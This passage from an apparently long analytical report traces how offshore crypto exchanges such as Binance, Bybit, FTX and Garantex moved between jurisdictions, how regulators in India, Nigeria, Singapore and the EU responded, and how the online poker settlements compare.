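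Paxful, a smaller platform where customers traded crypto directly with one another, also replaced its leaders but did not survive. It had advertised "buying without ID", shown banks anti-money-laundering policies that it did not enforce, and filed no suspicious activity reports until November 2019. It pleaded guilty in December 2025, and FinCEN counted the removal of the old leadership in its favor, according to Mayer Brown's *Virtual Currency Exchange Pleads Guilty to Criminal Charges* (2025). Prosecutors considered a $112.5 million fine appropriate but settled for $4 million because Paxful could not pay more. Paxful had already shut down by then. In an October notice, it said it would close on November 1 and blamed its former co-founders' misconduct and the cost of repairing its compliance. The reduced fine fits that explanation, but Paxful probably also lost some of the customers it had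 attracted with "buying without ID" when it began checking identities.

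## Exchanges that moved, and countries that shut them out

Austria could stop KuCoin's Vienna subsidiary but not its main exchange, because a crypto exchange needs software and staff but no branches, so it can run from almost anywhere. For years the largest exchanges responded to unfriendly regulators by moving to other countries. Governments that could not reach the company then had to find out whether they could block its customers from using the exchange.

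### Binance's search for a home

Zhao launched Binance in China in July 2017. That September, Chinese authorities banned public sales of new coins and told exchanges to close, so Binance moved to Japan. Japan had begun registering exchanges a few months earlier, but Binance served Japanese customers without registering. Japan's Financial Services Agency publicly warned it in March 2018. Binance promptly announced a move to Malta, whose prime minister welcomed it on Twitter.

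Journalists called Binance a Maltese company for the next two years. In February 2020 the Malta Financial Services Authority corrected them, saying it had not authorized Binance and did not supervise it. Zhao argued that Binance, like bitcoin, did not need a headquarters, and that its office was wherever he was.

The moves left no regulator responsible for the whole exchange, and a customer with a complaint could not easily tell which country's courts would hear it. The moves were also less complete than they sounded, since Binance still had staff in China, and Binance.US relied on them for some of its data.

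By 2021, Binance's lack of a headquarters had become a commercial problem. In June, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority barred its British company from regulated business, and Japan warned the exchange for a second time. Zhao said later that year that regulators wanted Binance to have a headquarters and that Ireland was part of his plans. Binance went to the Gulf instead. Dubai gave it a limited license in 2022 and a full one in April 2024, five months after its guilty plea in the United States.

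In December 2025 the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial zone with its own regulator and courts, authorized three Binance companies. One runs the exchange, another holds customers' assets and settles trades, and the third acts as a broker. Stock markets normally separate these jobs so that the firm matching the trades cannot use the customers' property. This was the first time a regulator had taken responsibility for Binance's global platform, which had launched more than eight years earlier. MGX, an investment company backed by the Abu Dhabi government, had put $2 billion into Binance in March 2025. The investment gives the government a financial reason to want Binance to do well, though it doesn't show that the regulator is lenient.

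Binance's return to Japan took almost as long. In November 2022 it bought a small exchange that was registered there, and in August 2023 it opened Binance Japan, which offered far fewer coins than the main platform. That November it stopped serving Japanese residents on the main platform. Japan got Binance to serve Japanese customers through a supervised local company, but this took more than five years from its first warning.

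### Bybit left first and applied later

Bybit, a derivatives exchange that Ben Zhou founded in 2018, operated from Singapore until it moved its headquarters to Dubai in 2022. It preferred to leave a market rather than fight a regulator there. It left Canada in 2023, a year after paying about C$2.5 million to settle a case with Ontario's securities regulator. It suspended service in the UK that October, as strict crypto advertising rules took effect, and withdrew from France in 2024 after the French markets regulator had publicly blacklisted it.

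Bybit then began to apply for licenses. Austria licensed its Vienna subsidiary in May 2025, three months after North Korean hackers had stolen about $1.5 billion from the main exchange. The United Arab Emirates gave Bybit a full license that October. In December it reopened in the UK without a British license of its own, because Archax, an authorized British firm, approved its advertising.

Bybit probably lost little from its exits. It kept the rest of its customers, and when it came back to Europe it could reach the whole EU through one license. It also had no American conviction, which may be why Austria accepted its application the year before Binance's European application failed.

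### India blocks nine exchanges

In March 2023, India brought crypto businesses under its money-laundering law, which required them to register with the Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU). The duty depends on what a firm does and "is not contingent on physical presence in India", according to the official statement quoted in LatestLY's *FIU issues notice to 9 offshore crypto platforms*. Like FinCEN's definition of a money services business, the duty covers foreign firms, which the Ministry of Finance confirmed in an answer to Parliament.

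On December 28, 2023, India's Financial Intelligence Unit sent nine offshore exchanges notices asking why it should not penalize them, and asked the technology ministry to block their websites, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Financial Intelligence Unit India (FIU IND) issues compliance Show Cause Notices* (2023). PYMNTS listed the nine as Binance, KuCoin, Huobi, Kraken, Gate.io, Bittrex, Bitstamp, MEXC Global and Bitfinex. Within about two weeks, Apple and Google had removed the apps from their Indian stores, and internet providers were blocking the websites.

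Customers could get around the block with a VPN, and Binance said that people who already had its app could keep trading. But the block made finding new customers much harder, and registered Indian exchanges were ready to take them.

| Exchange | What it did | Time taken | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| KuCoin | Registered in March 2024 | About 3 months from the notice | ₹3.45 million (about $41,000) |
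| Binance | Registered by May 2024 and reopened in August | About 4 and 7½ months from the notice | ₹188.2 million (about $2.25 million) |
| Bybit, which was not among the nine | Suspended service in January 2025, registered and reopened in February | About 6 weeks from suspension | ₹92.7 million (about $1.1 million) |

The FIU announced the Binance and Bybit penalties itself, and its director gave the KuCoin figure to reporters. Bittrex's international exchange had stopped trading weeks before the notice arrived. OKX, which was not on the list either, closed its Indian service by the end of April 2024.

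The other six exchanges probably did not register. The FIU counted only four offshore firms among its 49 registered exchanges in the year to March 2025. Binance, KuCoin, Bybit and the American exchange Coinbase, which registered that March, would account for all four.

Binance probably registered in India because it was losing new customers there and because registering was cheap and took only months. The fine can hardly explain the decision, since it was about one two-thousandth of what Binance had agreed to pay in the United States. The Indian case is also easier to interpret than the American ones, because no executive faced prison there and Binance could have left the market, as OKX did.

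India gained narrower oversight than a license would provide. FIU registration covers money laundering and does not test whether an exchange keeps its customers' coins safe. WazirX, an Indian exchange that had registered, lost more than $230 million to hackers in July 2024.

Registration did not settle tax claims either. India's government told parliament that investigators had found ₹8.24 billion of evaded sales tax at 17 crypto exchanges and recovered ₹1.22 billion, including interest and penalties. Most of the evaded sum appears to be the ₹7.2 billion that the tax authority demanded from Binance in August 2024, the month the exchange reopened in India.

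The blocks also did little to deter smaller exchanges. In October 2025, almost two years after the first notices, the FIU sent notices to 25 more offshore firms. They included BitMEX, which had checked every customer's identity for nearly five years but had still not registered in India.

### Nigeria detains two employees

Nigeria had a large crypto market but offered little to an exchange that wanted to comply. Its securities regulator declared Binance's local business illegal in June 2023, and its central bank barred banks from serving crypto firms until that December. Nigerians traded naira for dollar-linked coins on Binance, and the prices there served as an unofficial exchange rate.

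When the naira collapsed in early 2024, Nigerian officials blamed Binance. The central bank's governor said $26 billion had passed through Binance Nigeria in a year from people the authorities could not adequately identify. The concern about money laundering was reasonable, but the government's decision to float the currency in June 2023 probably explains much more of the fall than Binance does.

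Binance sent two employees to Abuja for talks, and the authorities detained them on February 26, 2024. One was Tigran Gambaryan, a former US tax investigator who ran Binance's work against financial crime. The other was Nadeem Anjarwalla, its regional manager for Africa, who escaped in March and left the country. Prosecutors charged Gambaryan alongside the company. Quick News Africa's *Alleged tax evasion* describes a four-count tax charge against Gambaryan and Binance, as well as a money-laundering case.

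By July Gambaryan was so ill that he came to court in a wheelchair, according to Quick News Africa's *Binance executive whisked into courtroom in wheelchair*. Nigeria dropped the charges against him and released him in late October, after eight months. Binance alleged that officials had sought a secret payment to end the case. The government denied this.

Nigeria got some of what it wanted. Binance stopped all trading in naira within two weeks of the arrests. A federal court ordered the company to give the country's financial crimes commission data on everyone trading from Nigeria, according to Quick News Africa's *Alleged terrorism financing*. But more than two years later, the tax authority still had no settlement. Binance proposed one in March 2026, and in July the judge postponed the case until September 24 so the two sides could keep negotiating, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026).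 A separate civil claim filed in 2025 sought $81.5 billion in damages and back taxes, far more than Binance could have earned from Nigerians.

The arrests quickly forced a market exit but created no working controls. One of the people arrested was an employee whose job was to stop criminal use of the exchange. Other companies now have a reason not to send such employees to meet Nigerian officials, although regulators need those meetings. Nigeria has since built some of the rules it lacked. Its securities regulator gave two local exchanges provisional licenses in August 2024, and two years later the Nigeria Revenue Service issued guidelines on taxing virtual assets, meant to give taxpayers certainty (Idowu (2026), in *Nigerian govt issues guidelines on taxation of cryptocurrency, virtual assets, imposes penalties*).

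### Singapore stops hosting exchanges for foreigners

India and Nigeria were protecting their own residents, while Singapore was dealing with crypto firms that had offices there but sold only to people abroad. Its main licensing law did not cover these firms because it applies to services for people in Singapore. In 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore told them to get a license or stop by June 30, with no transition period. A firm that continued faced a fine of up to S$250,000, and the people running it faced up to three years in prison.

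The authority said it would grant the new license only in extremely limited circumstances. It said it could not effectively supervise a business whose real activity took place abroad, and that such a business could damage Singapore's reputation if criminals used it. Most firms therefore had to leave by the deadline. Companies with an ordinary license to serve customers in Singapore, such as Coinbase and OKX's local subsidiary, could continue.

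Bloomberg reported that June that Bybit and another offshore exchange, Bitget, were considering moving staff to Dubai and Hong Kong. The policy stops firms that Singapore does not oversee from using its reputation to look respectable. It does not help customers elsewhere if the staff just move, but each country that shuts exchanges out leaves them fewer well-connected cities to choose from.

### One license for 27 countries

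Before the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), an exchange could build a European business from national registrations. Binance registered in France on May 4, 2022, according to *Binance France SAS* (2024), a record from the AMF, the French markets regulator. It had similar registrations in Italy, Spain and Poland. It could lose one country and keep the rest, as it did in 2023 when it left the Netherlands after failing to register there.

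MiCA replaced the national registrations with an EU-wide license, the kind KuCoin's Vienna subsidiary had obtained. Firms already operating under national rules had until July 1, 2026 to get one. Exchanges could still choose which country's regulator to apply to.

That choice encourages license-shopping, in which a firm applies wherever it expects the easiest treatment. Malta licensed OKX in January 2025, a month before OKX pleaded guilty in New York. In April Malta's anti-money-laundering agency fined OKX's European company about €1.1 million for earlier failings. In July a review by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, found that Malta had licensed one unnamed crypto firm before resolving some material issues. Regulators in France, Italy and Austria then asked for ESMA to supervise the biggest firms directly.

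| Exchange | Where it applied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OKX | Malta | Licensed January 2025 |
| Crypto.com | Malta | Licensed January 2025 |
| Bybit | Austria | Licensed May 2025 |
| Coinbase | Luxembourg | Licensed June 2025 |
| Kraken | Ireland | Licensed June 2025 |
| KuCoin | Austria | Licensed November 2025; ordered to stop November 2026 and appealing |
| Binance | Greece | Withdrew its application June 2026 |

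Coinbase had moved its French customers to its Luxembourg company by December 15, 2025, more than six months before the deadline. The AMF (2026) recorded the move when it struck the old company off its register. Binance announced its Greek application only in January 2026. People in the industry had expected it to try Malta or Latvia (Roberts, 2026, *Binance files for crucial EU-wide license*).

The application collapsed in June. *Binance vows to stay in Europe despite licence setback* (Howcroft, O'Donnell and Canepa) cites two people familiar with the process, who said that officials in Ireland, Latvia and Greece had all resisted Binance. The officials worried about its past penalties, its complicated structure, and what they saw as inadequate money-laundering controls and a culture of risk-taking. One source mentioned the influence of Zhao, who still owned the company. Regulators in the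 three countries coordinated closely, which helps stop a firm from getting around one country's objections by applying in another.

Binance disputed much of this. Its head of Europe, Gillian Lynch, said the company had contacted four or five regulators but applied only to Greece. She also said it employed about 1,500 compliance staff and that Zhao was "100% removed" from the company. Its co-chief executive, Richard Teng, told Reuters in July that Greek officials had said they would approve the application and that he did not know why they kept delaying.

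Binance has a fair complaint about the process. Greece never issued a formal decision, according to Unchained's *Binance suspends EU services by July 1*, so there are no published reasons for Binance to answer or for anyone else to assess. The officials' concerns reached the public only through anonymous sources. But Binance also withdrew its application, which spared it a formal refusal.

### After the deadline

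ESMA told unlicensed firms in June to "take immediate steps to wind down their EU activities in an orderly manner". AMF's *End of the MiCA transitional period* explains that a firm could do this by giving customers notice, then transferring their coins to a licensed provider or a private wallet. Binance had about two million customers in France alone, according to Hue's *Aucun gel soudain de vos actifs n’aura lieu* (2026).

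In August Binance was reportedly still letting people in EU countries open and verify accounts (Faridi (2026), in *Binance Is Reportedly Onboarding European Users*). By October European regulators were questioning its use of a narrow legal exemption to keep serving EU customers, according to Euronews' *EU watchdogs question Binance over unlicensed European operations* (2026). The exemption, part of MiCA, lets a firm outside the EU serve Europeans who approach it entirely on their own initiative. This is reasonable for a few determined customers, but an exchange so well known that it needs no advertising could try to apply the exemption to millions. Binance said it was working toward authorization, and ESMA said that enforcement was up to national authorities.

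The French business is closing anyway. Binance France planned to close its customers' accounts on December 31, 2026, and to start charging those who still held crypto there on November 29, according to *Binance quitte la France et facturera les comptes non vidés* (Baba Aissa, 2026). A company trying to keep its customers would be unlikely to charge them for staying, so this exit looks more serious than the 2019 ban on Americans, which Binance helped its best customers evade. In late November, Loupia (2026) was advising readers to move their coins elsewhere in *Binance prépare son retrait de l’UE. Où transférer vos cryptos ?*

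Binance has said it will apply again, this time probably in France, where judges have been investigating it since January 2025 on suspicion of money laundering and tax fraud.

### Shelter and access

These cases support two opposite readings. One is that rules fail as long as any country offers shelter. Binance became the world's largest exchange in the roughly six months between leaving China and receiving Japan's warning, and it kept that position for years without a headquarters. Every regulator that pushed it out had to rely on the next one to supervise it, and Malta never did. Blocked customers can also move to worse exchanges, so a ban can look better in national statistics than it is.

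The other interpretation is that firms return once a large market requires a license. Binance registered in India within five months of the notice and returned to Japan through an acquisition. Bybit left several countries and later came back with licenses. A friendly government can protect a company's founders and bank accounts, but it can't supply hundreds of millions of customers, so an exchange eventually has to deal with the governments of the countries where its customers live.

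The second reading fits the years since 2022 better, while the first explains how the exchanges grew big enough for licenses to be worth the cost. In 2017 Binance preferred to move, but by the time it wanted licenses it could afford 1,500 compliance staff. Neither the licenses nor the American settlement required it to give up the lead it had gained.

Restricting market access also brought exchanges into compliance only where the government gave them a way to comply. India cut off new customers and let exchanges register. Nigeria, which had no comparable process, detained Binance employees, and Binance left the country. Even where a process exists, a firm may be unable to complete it. Binance wanted a European license, but regulators who had read its American record did not want to grant one. Its willingness to apply is weak evidence that its controls have improved, since an unlicensed exchange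 has a strong reason to apply whether or not they have.

The closures in France apply to accounts held with Binance's French company. If those customers can open new accounts with the Abu Dhabi company by saying that the idea was their own, Europe will have repeated what happened in the United States in 2019, though with better documentation.

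## FTX and Garantex, exchanges that ended

Most of the exchanges that broke American rules stayed in business, but FTX and Garantex, which otherwise had little in common, did not. FTX courted regulators and collapsed in November 2022 because its founder had spent customers' money. Garantex operated mainly from Moscow and ignored American sanctions for almost three years before police seized its servers and websites in March 2025.

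### An exchange that asked for rules

Sam Bankman-Fried and Gary Wang opened FTX in 2019. Bankman-Fried already owned Alameda Research, a trading firm that became a market maker on the new exchange. The main platform, FTX.com, was offshore and barred Americans, who could use FTX US, a smaller company that had registered with FinCEN.

The Bahamas registered FTX's local subsidiary in September 2021, and FTX moved its headquarters there from Hong Kong. It then bought licensed businesses in other countries, including an exchange in Japan and LedgerX, a US derivatives exchange that the CFTC already supervised. Bankman-Fried testified to Congress and lobbied for a Senate bill that would have put the CFTC in charge of ordinary crypto trading. Binance had no headquarters at the time and had received repeated warnings from regulators, so FTX looked like the responsible alternative. Days after the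 bankruptcy, Bankman-Fried told a Vox reporter that his support for regulation had been "just PR".

### How customers' money reached Alameda

Wang and Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, pleaded guilty and testified against Bankman-Fried. Their evidence showed how the money moved:

1. In its early years FTX had trouble getting a bank account, so it told customers to wire dollars to accounts that Alameda controlled. FTX credited each customer's balance on its website, but Alameda had the cash.
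2. FTX let customers borrow against collateral, and its software closed a borrower's positions when the collateral ran short. Wang changed the code so that Alameda's balance could fall below zero without triggering this. Alameda's credit limit eventually reached $65 billion.
3. Alameda spent the money on risky trades and investments. Some of it paid for real estate and political donations, Bitcoin Magazine reported.
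4. In mid-2022 crypto prices fell and outside lenders asked Alameda for their money back. Alameda repaid them with billions of dollars more from FTX's customers, and Ellison sent lenders balance sheets that hid the debt.

Customers who logged in saw the correct balance the whole time.

Ordinary checks would have caught this. Brokers generally have to keep customers' money in separate accounts, and someone outside the trading business compares those accounts with what the firm owes them. FTX did neither, and Bankman-Fried controlled both companies. John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy and had overseen Enron's liquidation, said he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". He could not find an accurate list of FTX's bank accounts, and many of its companies had never held a board meeting.

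Supervisors missed the problem partly because each of them saw only a piece of the group. The Bahamas supervised the local subsidiary and FinCEN had registered the American one, but nobody supervised Alameda, which traded for itself. No regulator had inspected the software that exempted Alameda from automatic liquidation. Bankman-Fried also misled them. According to Investment Executive's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction*, judges found that he had reassured customers and regulators while spending customer funds, and had falsified records. FTX promoted its automatic liquidation software to the CFTC as a reason to let it handle customers' trades without brokers, while Alameda was exempt from the same kind of software on the main exchange.

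Two parts of the group did much better than the rest. FTX Japan's customers could withdraw their money in February 2023 because Japanese law had required the company to keep it separate. LedgerX stayed solvent, which the CFTC's chairman credited to his agency's rules on separating customers' property. Licenses protected customers when a regulator required the company to hold their assets separately and could check that it had. FTX's cooperation with regulators was not evidence that it kept customers' assets separate on its main exchange.

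### The run, the trial and the repayments

On November 2, 2022, CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth was in FTT, a token FTX had issued. Four days later Zhao said Binance would sell its own FTT, worth roughly half a billion dollars. Customers tried to withdraw about $6 billion in three days, and FTX halted withdrawals on November 8. Binance agreed to buy FTX but pulled out the next day. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11 with an $8 billion gap in its accounts.

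A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts a year later, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in March 2024. Kaplan found that customers had lost $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, and ordered him to forfeit the total, about $11 billion. Zhao was sentenced to four months in April. His sentence was shorter mostly because he had failed to check who his customers were, whereas Bankman-Fried had taken his customers' money.

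A federal appeals court upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction and sentence on June 12, 2026, though he still maintains that FTX was solvent and suffered only a run. His argument sounds better now than it did in 2022, because the bankruptcy estate has recovered enough to pay most customers more than 100% of their claims. FTX's early investment in the AI company Anthropic helped substantially, according to White's *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal*. Judge Parker wrote that customers "were defrauded as soon as Bankman-Fried transferred their money to Alameda", according to the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried*. It didn't matter to the court whether he expected to return the money or whether the investments later rose in value.

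Bankman-Fried also wanted to tell the jury that lawyers were involved in his decisions. The appeals court agreed with Kaplan that this risked creating "a misplaced air of legality", because he had not told the lawyers all the relevant facts. FTX's licenses probably gave its customers a similarly misplaced impression of legality.

In September 2026 Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* reports that he is challenging the use of evidence about victims' losses and the size of the forfeiture. The government's response was due on November 16. He has also applied for a presidential pardon, but Grigera Naón (2026) reported that a White House spokesperson considered his chances slight.

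FTX (2026) scheduled its fifth round of repayments, about $900 million, for July 31. According to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026), this brought total repayments to 105% of approved claims for most customers and 120% for people with small claims, while FTX was still reviewing disputed ones.

The percentages make the repayments look more generous than they were. The court valued coins at their prices on the day of the bankruptcy, when a bitcoin cost about $16,900. At the 120% rate, a customer who had one bitcoin gets about $20,200. When FTX sent its first payments in February 2025, a bitcoin cost more than $90,000.

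### Proofs of reserves

Within weeks of the collapse, Binance, OKX, Bybit and others published "proofs of reserves" to show that they still had their customers' coins. To prove its assets, an exchange lists its wallets and shows that it controls them, usually by signing a message with the wallets' private keys. Anyone can then read the balances on the blockchain.

Proving what an exchange owes is harder than proving what it holds, because customers' balances are private. The usual solution is a Merkle tree. Software turns each customer's account into a short code, then combines the codes in pairs, adding up the balances, until one code and one total remain. The exchange publishes both. Each customer can recompute the steps from their own account to the top, and would notice if the exchange had changed or omitted their balance. If its wallets contain at least the published total, the exchange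 can pay the customers in the tree.

An honest proof would have exposed FTX. At the bankruptcy its main exchange had 105 bitcoin left and owed customers nearly 100,000. A dishonest proof might have passed, at least earlier on:

- The proof covers a single moment, so FTX could have borrowed coins from Alameda for the day.
- An exchange can leave out its other debts, along with any customers who never check.
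- In a badly designed tree, a negative balance reduces the total. An account $8 billion below zero, like Alameda's, would have canceled $8 billion that FTX owed to everyone else.

Binance closed the third gap in 2023 by adding a cryptographic proof that no account in its tree is negative. The first two gaps remain wherever no independent party checks the books. The accounting firm Mazars examined Binance's bitcoin reserves after the collapse, then stopped such work for crypto clients in December 2022. In March 2023, the US audit regulator warned that these reports are not audits. They are also little evidence of security. Bybit and Binance had both published proofs since late 2022, but North Korean hackers still robbed Bybit in February 2025 and Binance in October 2026.

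### Where customers and lawmakers went next

Many customers moved their coins to private wallets. Those who kept trading often chose another offshore exchange, and Binance picked up much of FTX's business, though it had also dropped its fees on bitcoin trades that July. In December 2022 Binance's customers withdrew about $6 billion in three days, and it paid them. It still had not filed any suspicious activity reports with FinCEN. Binance had its customers' coins even though it was breaking money-laundering law, while FTX had spent its customers' coins despite being registered on several continents. A regulator who checks only an exchange's legal compliance, or only whether it still has its customers' coins, can easily be wrong about the other.

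FTX's collapse changed the law less than one might expect. New York's financial regulator told crypto firms in January 2023 to keep customers' coins separate from their own. In 2024, the Bahamas replaced the act under which it had registered FTX and set stricter rules on holding customers' assets. The EU's licensing law also requires separation, but negotiators had agreed on it months before FTX failed. Congress did not pass the bill Bankman-Fried had supported, partly because of his support.

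### Garantex under sanctions

Garantex opened in 2019 with an Estonian license. Estonia withdrew the license in 2022 over weak anti-money-laundering controls and links to criminal wallets, according to Finance Magnates' *US Sanctions Russia's Crypto Exchange, Executives Over $100 Million in Illicit Transactions*. OFAC sanctioned the exchange on April 5, 2022, for handling money from ransomware gangs and darknet markets.

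Garantex processed at least $96 billion in crypto before it closed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Garantex Cryptocurrency Exchange Disrupted in International Operation*. By one outside estimate, more than $60 billion of that came after the sanctions. Russia's invasion of Ukraine explains part of the growth, since Western governments had cut major Russian banks off from international payments, so ordinary Russians also needed another way to move money.

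Sanctions on an exchange depend on other firms refusing to deal with it. American exchanges tried to do this by blocking Garantex's known wallet addresses, so Garantex changed its operating wallets every day. Prosecutors said the changes tricked American companies into doing business with it.

Garantex did check some customers' identities. It gave Russian police identifying information about other customers, but when they asked about an account belonging to its co-founder, Aleksandr Mira Serda, it falsely told them the account was unverified, though it had his documents on file. It had the tools for a compliance program and used them selectively, much as Binance had with its American VIPs.

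The EU sanctioned Garantex in late February 2025. The next week Tether, which issues the most widely used dollar-linked coin, froze Garantex wallets holding more than 2.5 billion rubles, about $28 million. Garantex suspended all services, including withdrawals, according to Axios' *U.S. seizes Russian crypto exchange popular with cybercriminals* (2025). On March 6 the US Secret Service seized three of its web domains, and German and Finnish police seized its servers. American investigators had already copied its customer and accounting databases.

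Prosecutors charged Mira Serda and Garantex's technical administrator, Aleksej Besciokov. Indian police arrested Besciokov soon afterward, and he died in custody, ICIJ (2025) reported.

### Grinex takes over

Within weeks, Garantex's officers had a replacement running called Grinex, which was incorporated in Kyrgyzstan and took over the customers. Many of them had money stuck in the frozen wallets, so Grinex let them recover it in A7A5, a ruble-backed token that Tether could not freeze because a Kyrgyz company, Old Vector, had issued it.

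The United States sanctioned Grinex, Old Vector and the companies behind the token in August 2025. The sanctions cut many of Grinex's links to legitimate exchanges but left it with plenty of customers. According to the blockchain analysis firm Global Ledger, the share of Grinex's volume that passed through other centralized exchanges fell from about 49% before the sanctions to 14.5% afterward. Grinex still processed $9.25 billion between the sanctions and April 15, 2026. If it opened in March 2025, its monthly average volume fell by only about a fifth.

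Grinex suspended operations on April 16, 2026, and blamed Western intelligence services for a hack that took more than a billion rubles, according to Meduza's *Russia-linked crypto exchange involved in sanctions evasion suspends operations after hack* (2026). ThaiCERT's *Crypto Platform Grinex Shuts Down After $13.7 Million Breach* (2026) reported that the analysis firm Chainalysis doubted this and thought the movement of the coins fit insider fraud or an exit scam, in which operators close a business and keep the customers' money. The sum was about a third of an average day's trading volume, which seems small for a loss that would close an exchange, though Grinex may have had little money of its own to cover it.

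An earlier exchange, BTC-e, had ended in much the same way. In July 2017 Greek police arrested its alleged operator, Alexander Vinnik, at the request of the United States, American agents seized its domain, and FinCEN fined it $110 million. By September a successor called WEX had taken over the accounts. WEX gave customers part of their balances and tokens for the rest, then stopped paying withdrawals in mid-2018, and hundreds of millions of dollars disappeared. Vinnik pleaded guilty in the United States in 2024 and returned to Russia in a prisoner swap the next year. WEX and Garantex's successor each lasted about a year after the original exchange was seized, and neither repaid customers in full.

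The EU has since gone beyond listing individual exchanges. In April 2026 it adopted a ban on transactions with Russian and Belarusian crypto providers in general, according to *Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia*, from the Polish research institute PISM. The ban would cover a new exchange like Grinex as soon as it opened if it were based in Russia, but perhaps not if it were incorporated in Kyrgyzstan, as Grinex was. Britain still lists its targets individually, and in May it added the exchanges Exmo, Rapira, Bitpapa and HTX.

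### Who can settle

A settlement can only change a firm that wants something the government can give. Binance wanted bank accounts and licenses, and it earned so little from sanctioned customers that it could drop them and remain the same business. Garantex served many customers that other exchanges refused, and real checks would have driven them away. Its operators had little use for an American license and lived mostly out of prosecutors' reach. Prosecutors had nothing to offer Garantex in return for better behavior, so they could only use seizure and sanctions, which made the business smaller and riskier without reforming it.

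In October 2026 the exchanges Bitget and MEXC announced that they would stop serving customers in Russia and Belarus. KuCoin followed, citing regulatory compliance, according to The Moscow Times' *Crypto Exchange KuCoin Ends Services for Users in Russia and Belarus* (2026). KuCoin says it has about 45 million users, so it could do without its Russian customers, while Grinex had no comparable business elsewhere. An exit like this is a fairly small sacrifice and doesn't prove that an exchange has working controls. FinCEN accused MEXC of illicit activity the following month.

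Firms are also difficult to sort in advance. In 2018 Binance was secretly serving Iranians, and a year later Garantex had a license from an EU country. FTX fits neither group. It wanted access to lawful markets as much as any rival did, but a settlement over registration or identity checks would not have returned the $8 billion.

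## Online poker and ride-hailing, the same question in two other industries

The online poker site Full Tilt Poker failed much as FTX did, eleven years earlier. It had paid its owners out of its players' deposits and could not repay the players. Its rival PokerStars broke the same American law, paid a large settlement and eventually came back with a license. The ride-hailing company Uber started in many cities without permission. It did have a license in London, but the city twice refused to renew it.

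Online poker and ride-hailing are useful comparisons because enough time has passed to see how they turned out, but choosing them for that reason biases the sample. It leaves out companies that ignored the rules and failed early, and companies that quietly obeyed. Two cases chosen this way cannot establish how often rule-breaking firms come to accept oversight, but they can help show whether the exchanges' behavior depended on something peculiar to crypto.

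### PokerStars stays in America

PokerStars opened on the Isle of Man in about 2001 and made its money from the rake, a small cut of almost every hand. In October 2006 the United States made it a crime for gambling businesses to knowingly accept most payments for unlawful online bets. PartyPoker, then the market leader, stopped serving Americans, while PokerStars, Full Tilt and Absolute Poker continued to serve them.

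The companies could argue that their business was legal, because the 2006 act relied on other laws to define unlawful gambling and they said poker was a game of skill. But PokerStars' founder, Isai Scheinberg, later admitted knowing that he was breaking New York law and that the US government considered the business illegal, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *PokerStars Founder Pleads Guilty*.

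Poker companies needed American banks to process payments, and most banks refused, whereas the early offshore exchanges could take deposits in bitcoin. In *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Principals of Three Largest Internet Poker Companies* (2011), prosecutors alleged that the companies disguised players' payments as purchases from hundreds of fake online shops selling things like jewelry and golf balls. When banks caught on, the companies' payment processors offered to invest in small banks that were short of money. One Utah bank agreed to process poker payments in return for $10 million, and its vice chairman got a $20,000 "bonus".

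On April 15, 2011, prosecutors unsealed charges against eleven people, seized five web domains and froze about 76 bank accounts in 14 countries. Five days later PokerStars and Full Tilt agreed to stop offering real-money games to Americans. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *United States Enters Domain-Name Use Agreements with Two Online Poker Companies* (2011), the companies got their domains back to refund American players, an independent monitor would check their compliance, and they could keep serving players outside the United States.

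PokerStars refunded its American players and left. More than two years later, a New Jersey player complained to a reporter that 16,000 people had entered one of its Sunday tournaments, "None in America though." Binance agreed to a supervised ban on American customers more than four years after first announcing a ban. PokerStars was probably quicker because it lost its domains and bank accounts in a single day, while Binance kept both during years of investigation.

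### The rival that could not pay

Full Tilt signed the same agreement as PokerStars but didn't have the money for refunds. At the end of March 2011 it owed players about $390 million and had about $60 million in the bank. It had distributed more than $400 million to its owners while telling players their money was safe, and it went on accepting deposits from foreign players after the charges. Alderney, the Channel Island that had licensed Full Tilt, didn't suspend the license until June 2011. Prosecutors later charged Full Tilt's chief executive, Raymond Bitar, with running a Ponzi scheme, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney And FBI Assistant Director-In-Charge Announce The Arrest* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2012).

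Prosecutors then got PokerStars to cover the loss. In the settlement, PokerStars forfeited $547 million, some of which would compensate Full Tilt's American players, and had 90 days to make about $184 million available to Full Tilt's foreign players (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces $731 Million Settlement*, 2012). In return it received Full Tilt's assets. Neither company admitted wrongdoing.

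FTX's customers got no such rescue, because Binance backed out. Full Tilt's shortfall was about $330 million, which a profitable rival could afford, while FTX's was $8 billion.

The $731 million was about three-quarters of PokerStars' 2012 revenue. Sharon Cohen Levin, one of the prosecutors in charge of the civil case, is now FinCEN's monitor at Binance.

### New Jersey holds out for new owners

The settlement barred Isai Scheinberg from managing PokerStars, but his son Mark was its chief executive and leading shareholder. In June 2013 Mark agreed to forfeit another $50 million that the company had paid him.

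New Jersey legalized online gambling that year, and PokerStars sought a license. It had spent millions on lobbying, acquisitions and partnerships, hoping to return to the United States, according to GigaLaw's *New Jersey Denies Company's Online Poker License* (2013). In December the state's Division of Gaming Enforcement suspended its application for two years. The division mainly cited Isai's unresolved indictment and the role of other executives in the company's American business after 2006, as reported in the Associated Press's *NJ suspends PokerStars' online gambling plans*. It said PokerStars could come back sooner if its circumstances changed.

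They changed six months later, when the Canadian gambling company Amaya (2014) agreed to buy PokerStars and Full Tilt for $4.9 billion. The Scheinbergs and the other principals would leave, but Amaya planned to keep the executive team. New Jersey investigated over 90 employees and told Amaya to dismiss four senior executives who had "failed to establish the requisite good character, honesty and integrity", according to Manx Radio's *NJ DGE names unwanted executives*.

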